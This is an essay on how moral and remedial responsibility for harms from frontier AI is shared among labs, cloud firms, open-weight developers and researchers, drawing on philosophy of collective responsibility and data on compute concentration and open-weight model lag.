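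The date matters most under Lepora and Goodin's account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), because they judge an act only by "what could and should have been expected to occur" when the person had to decide. The student's contribution is the same in 2016 and 2026. It is far from the harm and one of hundreds, although the student can't take it back once others have copied the code. If, with made-up numbers, badness is 1, contribution is 0.05, shared purpose is 0, and responsibility rises from 0.1 in 2016 to 0.7 in 2026, then blame rises sevenfold, from 0.005 to 0.035. Blame still can't exceed 0.05, even if the student foresees everything.

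The student might object that someone else would soon have published the method anyway. Thompson rejects this excuse. Another argument against it comes from Katz, who discusses whether shoppers are complicit in wrongs by the companies they buy from. Katz argues that a purchase can help cause a harm even when so many other purchases contribute that this one makes no difference. The same could be true of a paper whose result three other groups were about to publish, though the student's contribution would then be less essential.

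The philosopher of science Heather Douglas offers a test that fits the student more directly. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she argues that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of what they do, intended or not. She borrows a distinction between recklessness, knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, creating one unknowingly when one should have known better. She is mainly concerned with scientists whose claims turn out to be false. The student's method does harm because it works, so applying her test here extends it somewhat beyond her central examples.

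On this test the 2016 student is neither reckless nor negligent toward the hospital. The 2026 student is negligent if they never think about misuse and the risk is unreasonable, and reckless if they recognise such a risk and publish anyway. But the risk may well be reasonable, because faster training also saves electricity and lets poorer universities do experiments they couldn't otherwise afford. A student who considers all this and then publishes has probably done nothing wrong, even if a criminal later benefits.

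*Shadows of science and responsibility* (Douglas, 2011), an essay on synthetic biology, argues that scientists who accept more oversight bear less responsibility but have less freedom to choose their work. If a student had to submit a paper to a review board with real power and relevant knowledge, some of the responsibility for the paper's consequences would pass to the board. Researchers who want to publish whatever they like without review can't consistently deny responsibility for the consequences.

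By 2026, the student from 2016 may be a professor. They still aren't to blame for not foreseeing the attack, but if they understand the method better than anyone, they may have a duty to help prevent another one.

### General tools

Defenders of the field reply that a faster training method serves everyone. Hospitals use it to read scans and weather services use it to improve forecasts, so blaming its inventor for one bad use looks like blaming the inventor of the spreadsheet for fraud. This is a good objection to blaming people for inventing general methods, because the inventor has no wrongful purpose and contributes little to any particular harm, and the benefits may make the risk reasonable.

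The argument that researchers can't foresee who will use a general tool is less persuasive when the tool is general only in theory. Anyone can read a paper on coordinating tens of thousands of chips, but hardly anyone outside the frontier developers and their suppliers has that many, so the authors can predict fairly well who will use the technique. Even a method that halves everyone's training costs helps the largest developers most in absolute terms, because they spend the most on training. None of this makes publication wrong, but these authors can't truthfully say they had no idea who would use their work.

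### Failing to organise

Researchers' shares of blame look small when considered individually. Virginia Held argued in her 1970 article *Can a Random Collection of Individuals be Morally Responsible?* that an unorganised group can sometimes be responsible for failing to become an organised one, which offers a way to hold researchers responsible together.

*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) retells Held's main example with a change. A few strangers on an underground train watch a bully beat a defenceless person. The bully is too strong for any one of them to stop, but two together could stop him, and nobody moves. Held thought that people would blame the collection of strangers "for its failure to act as a group", and that the blame would then fall on every member, perhaps in very different proportions. She added that all of them might be responsible for not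 organising, even if none was responsible for not doing what an organised group should have done.

By this argument, an AI researcher who could never restrain frontier development alone might still be at fault for not helping to create a body that could. The size of the field would not excuse its members, because only a large number of people could restrain frontier development.

Schmid raises two objections. First, it's unclear what each passenger is supposed to have failed to do. None of them could subdue the bully alone, and none had a duty to risk being badly hurt. They did have a duty to try to organize the others, but that is an individual duty, so it doesn't explain why the *collection* is to blame. Second, one passenger might beg the others for help while they all look away. The group would still fail to act, but this passenger would have done nothing wrong, so the blame can't fall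 on every member.

These objections are compatible with a more modest claim about the machine learning field, that each researcher may have a duty to try, for example by proposing to a conference a rule on dangerous results. A researcher who proposes the rule and loses the vote is like the passenger who asked for help.

An example in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson, 2007) bears on whether the field as such could be to blame. An injured person lies under a girder that two people could lift together. If the two can't communicate, neither is to blame. If one refuses even to consider what they could do together, that person is individually responsible. If they consider it together but argue about whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim dies, they may be responsible as a group. Petersson accepts group responsibility in the last case because the two have at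 least thought about their options *as a group* and acted wrongly with respect to them.

The field easily satisfies the first condition, since its members meet at conferences, review each other's papers and argue online, and no regime prevents them from talking. But machine learning researchers disagree about how bad the danger is and what to do about it, whereas the passengers on the train can see the victim and know what would help. Some researchers want limits on large training runs, while others think limits would give a few companies more power. Held's argument is strongest where the need to act is obvious, as with a paper that explains how to break into hospital networks and has no other obvious use. It is much weaker as an argument for a general duty to slow frontier AI down.

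### What researchers think of the risks

A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), gives some idea of how obvious the need seems to researchers. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing between January 2020 and February 2024. They sent a questionnaire to 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

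Asked to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, 87% said that the benefits were greater or that the two were in balance, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, 28% thought so. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, researchers gave a wide range of answers:

| Main worry | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
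| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control of AI systems | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Respondents were asked for their single greatest worry, so the low figure for existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, doesn't show that the other researchers dismissed it. But it does suggest that the field was far from all focused on the same danger. Nearly a quarter of the responses mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. O’Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses.

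Researchers seemed more willing to accept responsibility in another answer. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. O'Donovan and colleagues interpret this as a desire to take responsibility, but the question doesn't define "the people who create AI systems". An academic who publishes a training method might have been thinking of OpenAI when agreeing. A majority also said that the technology industry had too large a role in setting research priorities, which is consistent with many of them seeing the companies as separate from themselves.

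The survey also ran earlier than its publication date suggests, from 20 June to 22 July 2024. That was two years before the attack on Hugging Face, and researchers may have become more worried since. People who care about such questions were probably more likely to reply, and the questionnaire was available only in English. It asked about risks and responsibilities in general, but not about what researchers thought they could do together, which is what Petersson would need to know.

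### Research that has nothing to do with frontier models

Much of the machine learning field has no obvious connection with frontier models. One example is a biologist who trains a small network to recognise birdsong. It seems absurd to blame such people for an attack by a model they never helped to build.

Petersson faces a similar problem when he asks whether a whole population is to blame for not overthrowing a brutal regime. He thinks nationality is too crude a test of responsibility, since remote shepherds may have no idea that a revolt is possible. He proposes first asking who was causally involved and who could have acted with others, and then what those people thought they were doing. People with a talent for leadership may be individually at fault for not starting a revolt, even if the population as a whole is not.

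The same procedure would pick out a much smaller group within machine learning. It would include researchers whose work clearly helps to train large general-purpose models, those who take money from frontier developers for that purpose, and senior people, such as conference chairs and heads of laboratories, who could get others to act. A doctoral student with a general method would be a borderline case, and the birdsong specialist would not be included on the basis of methods.

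The other three grounds apply to more of the field, but they support only light duties. The birdsong specialist may teach an introductory course to future employees of frontier developers, and can mention misuse in it. When reviewing a paper on hacking agents, the specialist can ask what precautions the researchers took. And if a local hospital wants to know whether a salesman's claims about an AI system are plausible, the specialist can probably judge them better than anyone else in town.

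## The case for shared but unequal responsibility

The companies and the field can both be responsible for frontier AI, to different degrees and for different things. A birdsong specialist may have a light duty and OpenAI a heavy one. A developer that releases a model behind a weak filter may owe money to people the model harms, while the academics who best understand the model's training may owe them only advice. The hard part is working out who owes what. Philosophers who write about factory labour, global poverty and climate change face the same problem, and several of their answers apply here.

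### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) began with activists who handed out leaflets outside shops such as Gap and Nike, asking customers to take responsibility for conditions in factories on the other side of the world. Many people found this absurd, because shoppers don't run the factories. Young agreed that factory owners who break the law deserve punishment. But the chain of firms between worker and shopper was very long (the retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries), and factory owners near the bottom could plausibly say that a cheaper competitor would take the order if they raised wages.

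She called the result a structural injustice. It arises when many people and organisations pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and the combined effect threatens large groups with domination or deprivation while it enriches or empowers others. The usual way of assigning responsibility, which Young called the liability model, is poorly suited to such cases because it requires particular agents who caused a harm voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. She still applied it to the thugs who beat workers and the managers who hire them. She added a *social connection model*, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process shares a responsibility to change it.

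This responsibility mainly concerns the future and carries no blame. Punishing a guilty manager doesn't cancel anyone else's share. People also have to question practices that count as normal under the liability model, such as how much brands spend on advertising. And they can fulfil the responsibility only by acting together. One shopper who gives up a brand changes nothing in the factory, but in 2003 Milwaukee's council voted to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions.

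Young's model fits some AI harms much better than others. The liability model already handles a break-in that follows from one company's careless release. The race between developers is closer to what Young described, because investors, customers and researchers who chase benchmark scores also keep it going through behavior everyone regards as normal. The race is less obviously an injustice in her sense. The best argument would be that the public bears risks it never agreed to while a few firms collect most of the gains.

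The 2005 essay leaves open how much each participant should do. Young (2006), in a longer version of the same essay, began to answer that question, and her book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) uses four considerations:

- *Power* is how much influence the agent has over the process.
- *Privilege* is how much the agent gains from it. A well-off shopper can have a lot of privilege and very little power.
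- *Interest* is how much the agent stands to gain from changing it. Garment workers have the strongest interest of all, so Young counts them among the responsible, though they often need other people's support to act.
- *Collective ability* is how easily the agent can act through groups that already exist, such as a trade union.

Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, points out that Young applies these considerations only at a second step. She first asks who participates in the process, and only participants have any responsibility to change it. Gunnemyr rejects that first step. If a group of outsiders could spare many children from prostitution, they would seem to have a duty to try, even though they had no part in the trade. He also asks whether shareholders could shed their responsibility by selling their shares, which Young leaves unclear. Similar cases arise in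 AI. A network security expert who has never trained a model may be able to protect hospitals from AI agents, and a chief scientist who resigns from a frontier developer still knows how its models work.

### Miller's connections and the climate debate

Gunnemyr would replace participation with several other grounds for responsibility, such as having caused the injustice, profiting from it, having ties to its victims or being able to end it. His list closely resembles one by the political theorist David Miller. In *Distributing responsibilities*, Miller (2001) starts from the people in trouble and asks who has a special obligation to put their situation right. He calls this obligation remedial responsibility. Like the fire brigade's duty to put out fires, it doesn't require blame.

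According to Dzah's *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (2017), Miller's 2007 book uses six connections between those who suffer and those who might help, and gives them equal weight. The six are causal responsibility, moral responsibility (blame), outcome responsibility (answering for the results of one's choices even without fault), benefit, community with the victims, and the capacity to help. Dzah would put capacity first, because a country that committed a historical wrong may be unable to repair it.

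Miller insists that somebody must be responsible whenever people can relieve suffering, because letting it continue would be "morally intolerable" (quoted in Brooks, 2011, *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*). List warned that a missing culprit doesn't prove that some group must be responsible. The two positions are compatible because List was writing about blame and Miller about repair, and a hospital needs its lost records back even if nobody is to blame for the loss.

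In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) discusses how to share responsibility for dealing with climate change. People in that debate commonly appeal to five principles: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. Effectiveness mostly follows ability, but the others need some adjustment for AI.

Climate change is largely the result of what people have already done, so the share of the burden that each person deserves can depend on their past emissions. Much of the harm that people fear from frontier AI hasn't happened yet, but the share each person deserves can depend instead on the risks they create. If it does, anyone who builds AI systems for a living owes more than someone who doesn't.

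Need usually counts as a reason to ask less of poor countries in climate policy, because cutting emissions is expensive. But responsibility for steering AI brings influence as well as burdens. Excusing the people most exposed to AI's harms could shut them out of decisions about it, so it may be better to give them more responsibility, along with the means to act on it. For a similar reason, equality can mean either equal shares of responsibility or unequal shares that spread AI's risks and benefits more evenly.

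Ability limits all the other principles, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But ability can change. A university without enough compute can't test a frontier model this year, though a government could buy it some. If there are good reasons for universities to share the work, somebody may have a duty to give them the means. Assigning responsibility by ability alone would also give more influence to the companies that already have the most, which is what Konwinski complained about.

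### Responsibility along the supply chain

All these principles depend on knowing who did what, which is hard to find out because one firm trains a model, another builds it into a product, and others may add software or instructions on top. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on two earlier works about this problem. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argued that as systems become more modular, responsibility for building and running them falls on many actors instead of a single organisation. Widder and Nafus interviewed AI engineers and found that they took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled and tended to leave the rest to whoever came before or after them in the chain. For example, the maker of a training tool would leave misuse to the product team, which would in turn blame the model.

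The engineers often can't see much further than their own component. Researchers call the limit of an actor's view of its supply chain the *accountability horizon*. *Position is Power* (2025) illustrates it with system prompts, which are a company's standing instructions to a model. Each firm in the chain can add its own prompts but sees only those, even though the combined prompts can change the model's behaviour considerably.

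Limited foresight partly excuses people for past harm, but it is a poor excuse for firms that could foresee more if they shared information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that knowledge of risks stays inside individual firms mostly because of commercial confidentiality, which is largely their own choice. Other risks arise only when components interact, so nobody may notice them until the finished system is in use. The paper recommends allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system. Neither Young nor Miller lists knowledge separately, and including it suggests that everyone in the chain has a duty to pass on what they know.

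### Five actors and ten hospitals

Suppose that criminals use AI agents to break into the networks of ten hospitals. Six of the attacks use a frontier lab's model and four use copies of an open-weight model. Consider five actors:

- The *frontier lab* knew from its tests that its model could break into networks, and released it behind a weak filter. It spends more than it earns.
- The *cloud company* hosts the lab's model but owns no part of the lab. It also unknowingly rented chips to the criminals behind one of the open-weight attacks.
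- The *open-weight developer* published its model without testing whether it could break into networks.
- The *university group* published a training method in 2018 that every large model now uses, including both of these.
- The *imaging researcher* works at an eleventh hospital and trains small networks to find tumours in scans. None of this work went into either model.

The table ranks them from most responsible (1) to least (5), with an equals sign for ties.

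| Principle | Frontier lab | Cloud company | Open-weight developer | University group | Imaging researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, capacity or ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Causal connection, by number of attacks | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Blame | 1 | 3= | 2 | 3= | 3= |
| Benefit or privilege | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Interest or need | 3= | 3= | 3= | 2 | 1 |
| Collective ability | 3= | 3= | 3= | 1 | 2 |
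| Equal shares | 1= | 1= | 1= | 1= | 1= |

The lab has the most power because it can fix the filter, watch accounts or withdraw the model. The cloud company can do little more than cut a customer off. The open-weight developer can't recall its copies, but it controls its next release. The university group can't withdraw a method that everyone knows. But this order depends on the attack. The lab can do almost nothing about copies of somebody else's model, and the cloud company has the most power over those, at least when criminals rent their chips.

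Ranking contributors by the number of attacks they are connected to moves the university group from fourth place to first. Its method is in both models, so it is connected to all ten attacks, compared with seven for the cloud company, six for the lab and four for the open-weight developer. But an electricity supplier might also be connected to all ten. The count measures how widely a contribution spread, which is very weak evidence of how much it mattered.

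The lab ranks first again for blame, followed by the developer that skipped its tests. The same two lead for outcome responsibility, and also for desert if desert depends on who created the risk. The cloud company ranks first for benefit because the lab pays it whether or not the lab makes a profit. The open-weight developer gains customers for its other services, and the university group gains citations.

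The imaging researcher ranks last for power, causal connection and benefit, but first for interest, since the eleventh hospital could be next. Miller's community connection would have the same effect. The university group ranks second for interest because university networks are often easy targets too.

The row for collective ability is the least certain. Academics can act through conferences and hospital staff through their associations. The three companies come last only on the assumption that competition law forbids them to agree on limits. If the law allowed it, they might well come first, because there are so few of them. Equal shares of responsibility seem wrong here because only one of the five knew about the weak filter.

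With tied places split evenly, the average rank across the first six rows is 2.5 for the lab, 2.7 for the university group, 2.8 for the cloud company, 3.3 for the open-weight developer and 3.7 for the imaging researcher. The university group ranks almost level with the lab because of a method from 2018, although the lab knowingly released a dangerous model. This average is cruder than anything Miller proposes, and ranks ignore the size of the gaps, but it shows a problem with giving every principle equal weight. Blame helps decide who should pay for past damage, power helps decide who should control the models, and interest helps decide who should have a say in the controls. The single score in the Delphi survey hid similar differences.

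If each principle applies only to the matter it suits, the five actors have different duties. The lab should help compensate the six hospitals, repair the filter or withdraw the model, and tell the cloud company and likely targets what its tests found. The open-weight developer owes the other four hospitals some compensation and must test its next model before publishing it. The cloud company owes no compensation on these facts, but it should check who rents chips in bulk and act quickly on reports of abuse.

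The university group owes nothing for the past. Its members should explain the method to anyone building defences, and they can urge conferences to adopt rules on dangerous results. The imaging researcher has an even smaller duty, which might amount to asking the hospital to keep offline backups and telling its association which equipment would be most dangerous to lose.

Young requires that a responsible person participate in the process, and it is unclear whether the imaging researcher does. Someone who uses the same software libraries as the frontier lab and reviews for the same conferences is arguably a participant, though a very minor one. On Gunnemyr and Miller's account this hardly matters, because ties to the victims or a capacity to help can be enough to make someone responsible.

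### Can the strongest hide among the rest?

Sharing responsibility among everyone could make it easier for the most powerful companies to avoid blame. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed could always point to someone else in the supply chain, and a frontier lab can do the same, with better lawyers to argue its case. Kwon was probably right that safety takes "a collective effort", but a company with no intention of changing could use the same words.

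Young's model is vulnerable here because it assigns no blame and leaves people some discretion over how to act. Gunnemyr compares this to a parent's responsibility to see that a child learns to swim, where the parent decides how and when. A lab might fund a few university fellowships and declare its share done. *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities* (Brooks 2002) raises a related objection to Miller's theory, that a state could cause suffering, be to blame for it, and still escape the duty to relieve it. In the hospital case, this would happen if the cloud company had to pay for everything because it had the most money.

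Young can reply that her model supplements liability, so a lab that carelessly released an AI model still has to answer for it. She also left blame out for a practical reason, which is that people who feel accused tend to defend themselves and accuse someone else, and when a problem is structural they can nearly always find someone to accuse. Avoiding blame seems sensible with imaging researchers. It is less convincing for a company that has already done wrong, since public blame may be one of the few things that make it change.

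Specific duties are harder to evade. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, had described in 1996. One is the problem of many hands, and part of the paper's answer is to settle who is accountable, for what and to whom. For example, a rule could require a lab to tell a hospital within 48 hours if one of the lab's agents has entered the hospital's network. That rule settles all three questions, whereas "the AI community should act responsibly" settles none, and anyone with the records can check whether the lab complied.

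These duties also don't have to add up to a fixed total. The lab's duty to repair its filter doesn't shrink if the university group gives advice on defences. Thompson said much the same about blame. Szigeti (2015), in *Seumas Miller*, discusses the philosopher Seumas Miller's stronger claim (unrelated to David Miller's theory) that each participant can be fully responsible for a harm they produced together. Szigeti worries that this would make responsibility a poorer guide to action. People deciding what to do should pay particular attention to acts of theirs that could be necessary or sufficient for a harm, and they may overlook those acts if everyone is fully responsible anyway.

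Compensation is harder, because a hospital's losses *are* a fixed sum. If the lab pays less, either someone else must pay more or the hospital bears part of the loss, so a rich defendant gains by arguing that others should contribute. Some legal systems address this with joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, who must then pursue the others for their shares.

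Even when everyone has a specific duty, somebody has to act first. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams considers who that should be when a state fails to act and companies might have to step in. He thinks ranking agents by capacity alone is too simple, and adds two other grounds. Brooks and Dzah both favour a two-stage procedure, and Dzah separates identifying the wrongdoer from finding someone able to repair the damage. In the hospital case, the lab and the open-weight developer would have to act first, and others would take over only where those two could not. If the open-weight developer had gone bankrupt, a government might have to pay for its share of the repairs. But a solvent lab that could fix its own filter could not pass that job to anyone else.

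## How concentrated frontier development is

If frontier developers have to act first, somebody has to decide which organisations are frontier developers. There are perhaps a dozen if one counts by training compute. Other criteria give two, five or at least twenty, and a company near the top of one list can be missing from another.

### Counting the developers

By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated took at least 10^25 operations to train, the EU's threshold. Twelve organisations trained them. OpenAI trained eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu trained two each, and NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco trained one each.

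The bottom of this list is uncertain. Many developers don't reveal how much compute they used, so Epoch AI often had to estimate it from a model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also couldn't rule out 22 other models, though it thought they were below the threshold. An organisation stays on the list however far behind it later falls, because one large training run is enough to qualify. Alibaba has probably joined since, which would make thirteen organisations.

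Only two models on the same list meet California's threshold of 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The highest figure for an OpenAI model was 6.4 × 10^25, though several of the company's models had no figure. Using this list and threshold to define the frontier in 2025 would leave out OpenAI, which is hard to justify.

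Counting by capability gives a different list. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single score for overall capability. In May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Three Chinese developers came next: Moonshot with 151.6, Alibaba with 150.2 and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) with 149.9. Four developers were within five points of the top score, and at least seven were within ten. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, are roughly eight points apart. The choice of cut-off is arbitrary, and the margins of error for OpenAI's and Moonshot's scores overlap.

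The two criteria give the most different results for the Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, below both legal thresholds, and that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 (another speculative figure). Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4, with less than an eightieth of the compute.

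A third way is to count the developers with access to the most compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the new name for xAI. These are probably the top five, although little is known about how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own models.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI uses the loosest criterion. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* counts "notable" models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or attracted many citations. At least 20 organisations released one in 2025, including Tsinghua University and the University of Illinois.

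| Criterion | Organisations | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model above 10^26 operations (2025 list) | 1 or 2 | xAI, perhaps Anthropic |
| Within 5 points of the top capability score (May 2026) | 4 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta |
| Used the most compute (end of 2025) | 5 | The same four and xAI |
| Within 10 points of the top capability score (May 2026) | At least 7 | The same four, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai |
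| Trained a model above 10^25 operations (2025 list) | 12 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco |
| Released a notable model in 2025 | At least 20 | Mostly companies, with a few universities and nonprofits |

Voluntary commitments are a poor way to count frontier developers because they show something about a company's willingness to accept obligations but very little about what its models can do. Companies choose whether to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and small firms that train nothing near the frontier can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 even though it trains some of the most capable models.

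Capability seems the best guide to who might create a new danger next year, and by that measure there are about four to seven such developers. Compute has the advantage that a developer knows how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capability until the model exists. But a compute threshold includes Aramco and misses Moonshot.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, if past trends continued. Its more extreme scenarios ranged from about 10 to 80 for 2027. These are counts of models, not developers, and one company can train several.

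The same projection includes far fewer models close to the *largest* training run. In the past, about three models a year have typically used more than a tenth of that run's compute, and the trend leads to only eleven in 2030. So the number of frontier developers may well stay near a dozen, if "frontier" means close to the best at the time. Many more developers will probably be able to match the 2025 frontier by 2030.

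### The size of the field

The machine learning field is thousands of times larger by any of these counts. Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), an early version of a chapter in the AI Index. About 196,000 of the 2024 papers were about machine learning. These figures are approximate because they cover only papers in English and depend on software that sorts papers by topic.

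Paper counts don't measure the number of researchers, since many researchers write several papers a year. The University College London survey drew on a list of more than 165,000 people, which suggests that "tens of thousands" of researchers is, if anything, an underestimate. Attendance at 16 large AI conferences reached about 101,000 in 2025, with 26,400 at NeurIPS, the largest. These totals include people who joined online and presumably count people once for each conference they attended.

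Most people who publish AI research don't work for companies. Among the 2024 papers for which Stanford HAI could identify the type of employer, 68.1% came from universities, 12.4% from government institutions and 11.5% from industry. In the United States, industry's share was nearly a quarter, still well below that of universities.

Companies produced 93 of the 102 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, or 91.2%. Universities produced two on their own and five with companies.

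The number of notable models per country depends on the version of the AI Index. The early version counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, while the later one counts 59, 35 and 8. Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones, to the database behind both versions. The early version uses a copy from 12 February 2026, and the later one uses a copy from 22 April. A model with authors in two countries counts once for each. Industry's share (91.6% in the early version) and the ratio of American to Chinese models hardly changed between versions.

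The 91% figure is good evidence that universities rarely build important models alone, but weaker evidence that a handful of companies control the frontier. The 93 models include work by firms such as LG that few people would call frontier developers, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released fewer than half of them. The selection may also favour companies somewhat, because a model can count as notable in the database for its wide use or high training cost. A selection based on scientific interest might include more models from universities.

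### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Compute is often the main evidence that a few companies control frontier AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad.

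All these estimates convert different chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents by comparing their maximum rated speeds. A chip's usefulness depends on the job, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The data also don't cover every owner.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the five owners, because they rent almost all the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google and Meta, by contrast, own far more chips than their frontier laboratories use. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business use of its own Gemini models as well as outside customers. Meta needs a large part of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its platforms.

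According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Under this deal, one frontier developer trains or runs its models on chips that a direct competitor owns.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute each of the five leading developers was using at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

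| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has more computing power. The estimate for DeepMind spans a wide range because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the laboratory and other uses. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses.

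The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Whether that is more than half of the world's AI compute depends on how long new chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add up to about five percentage points. The five developers' share is probably less than half, but it could be more.

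Much of the rest probably goes to smaller language-model companies, to people who run open-weight models, and to uses such as recommending videos, generating images and doing biology. Even the five leaders don't use all their compute to make new models. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and about half to answer users' requests.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute may be growing. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, while the big cloud companies increase their investment by around 70% a year. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with two developers that together have a fifth of the world's compute. If they quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have about two fifths after two and a half years and around four fifths after five.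 They could hardly sustain that growth for longer without an enormous increase in investment, which was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

An owner can refuse to host a training run, but only the user designs it. Google and Meta are among both the top five owners and the top five users, so the two lists together contain only eight companies. A government would need to contact only a few companies to reach everyone who designs the largest training runs and nearly everyone who could refuse to host them.

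Chip manufacture is even more concentrated, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips. But hardly anyone would say TSMC was more responsible than OpenAI for the Medicare breach. The case against the developers depends on both their knowledge of a particular model and their say in its release, and a company doesn't gain either by being hard to replace. Being hard to replace does give a company influence over the whole industry, and perhaps a duty to use it in an emergency.

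### How long a lead lasts

The leaders' advantage in chips gives them only a short lead in capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 comparison put the lag at three months. The difference may be noise, but open-weight models don't seem to be catching up on general capability.

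Open-weight models are somewhat further behind in breaking into computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the strongest open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On one of the longer tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

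That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also didn't try very hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than they appear. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, but it used a different measure, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

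A future advance at the frontier could widen the gap between closed and open-weight models again. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The progress of open-weight models up to June does not guarantee that their successors will match those gains as quickly.

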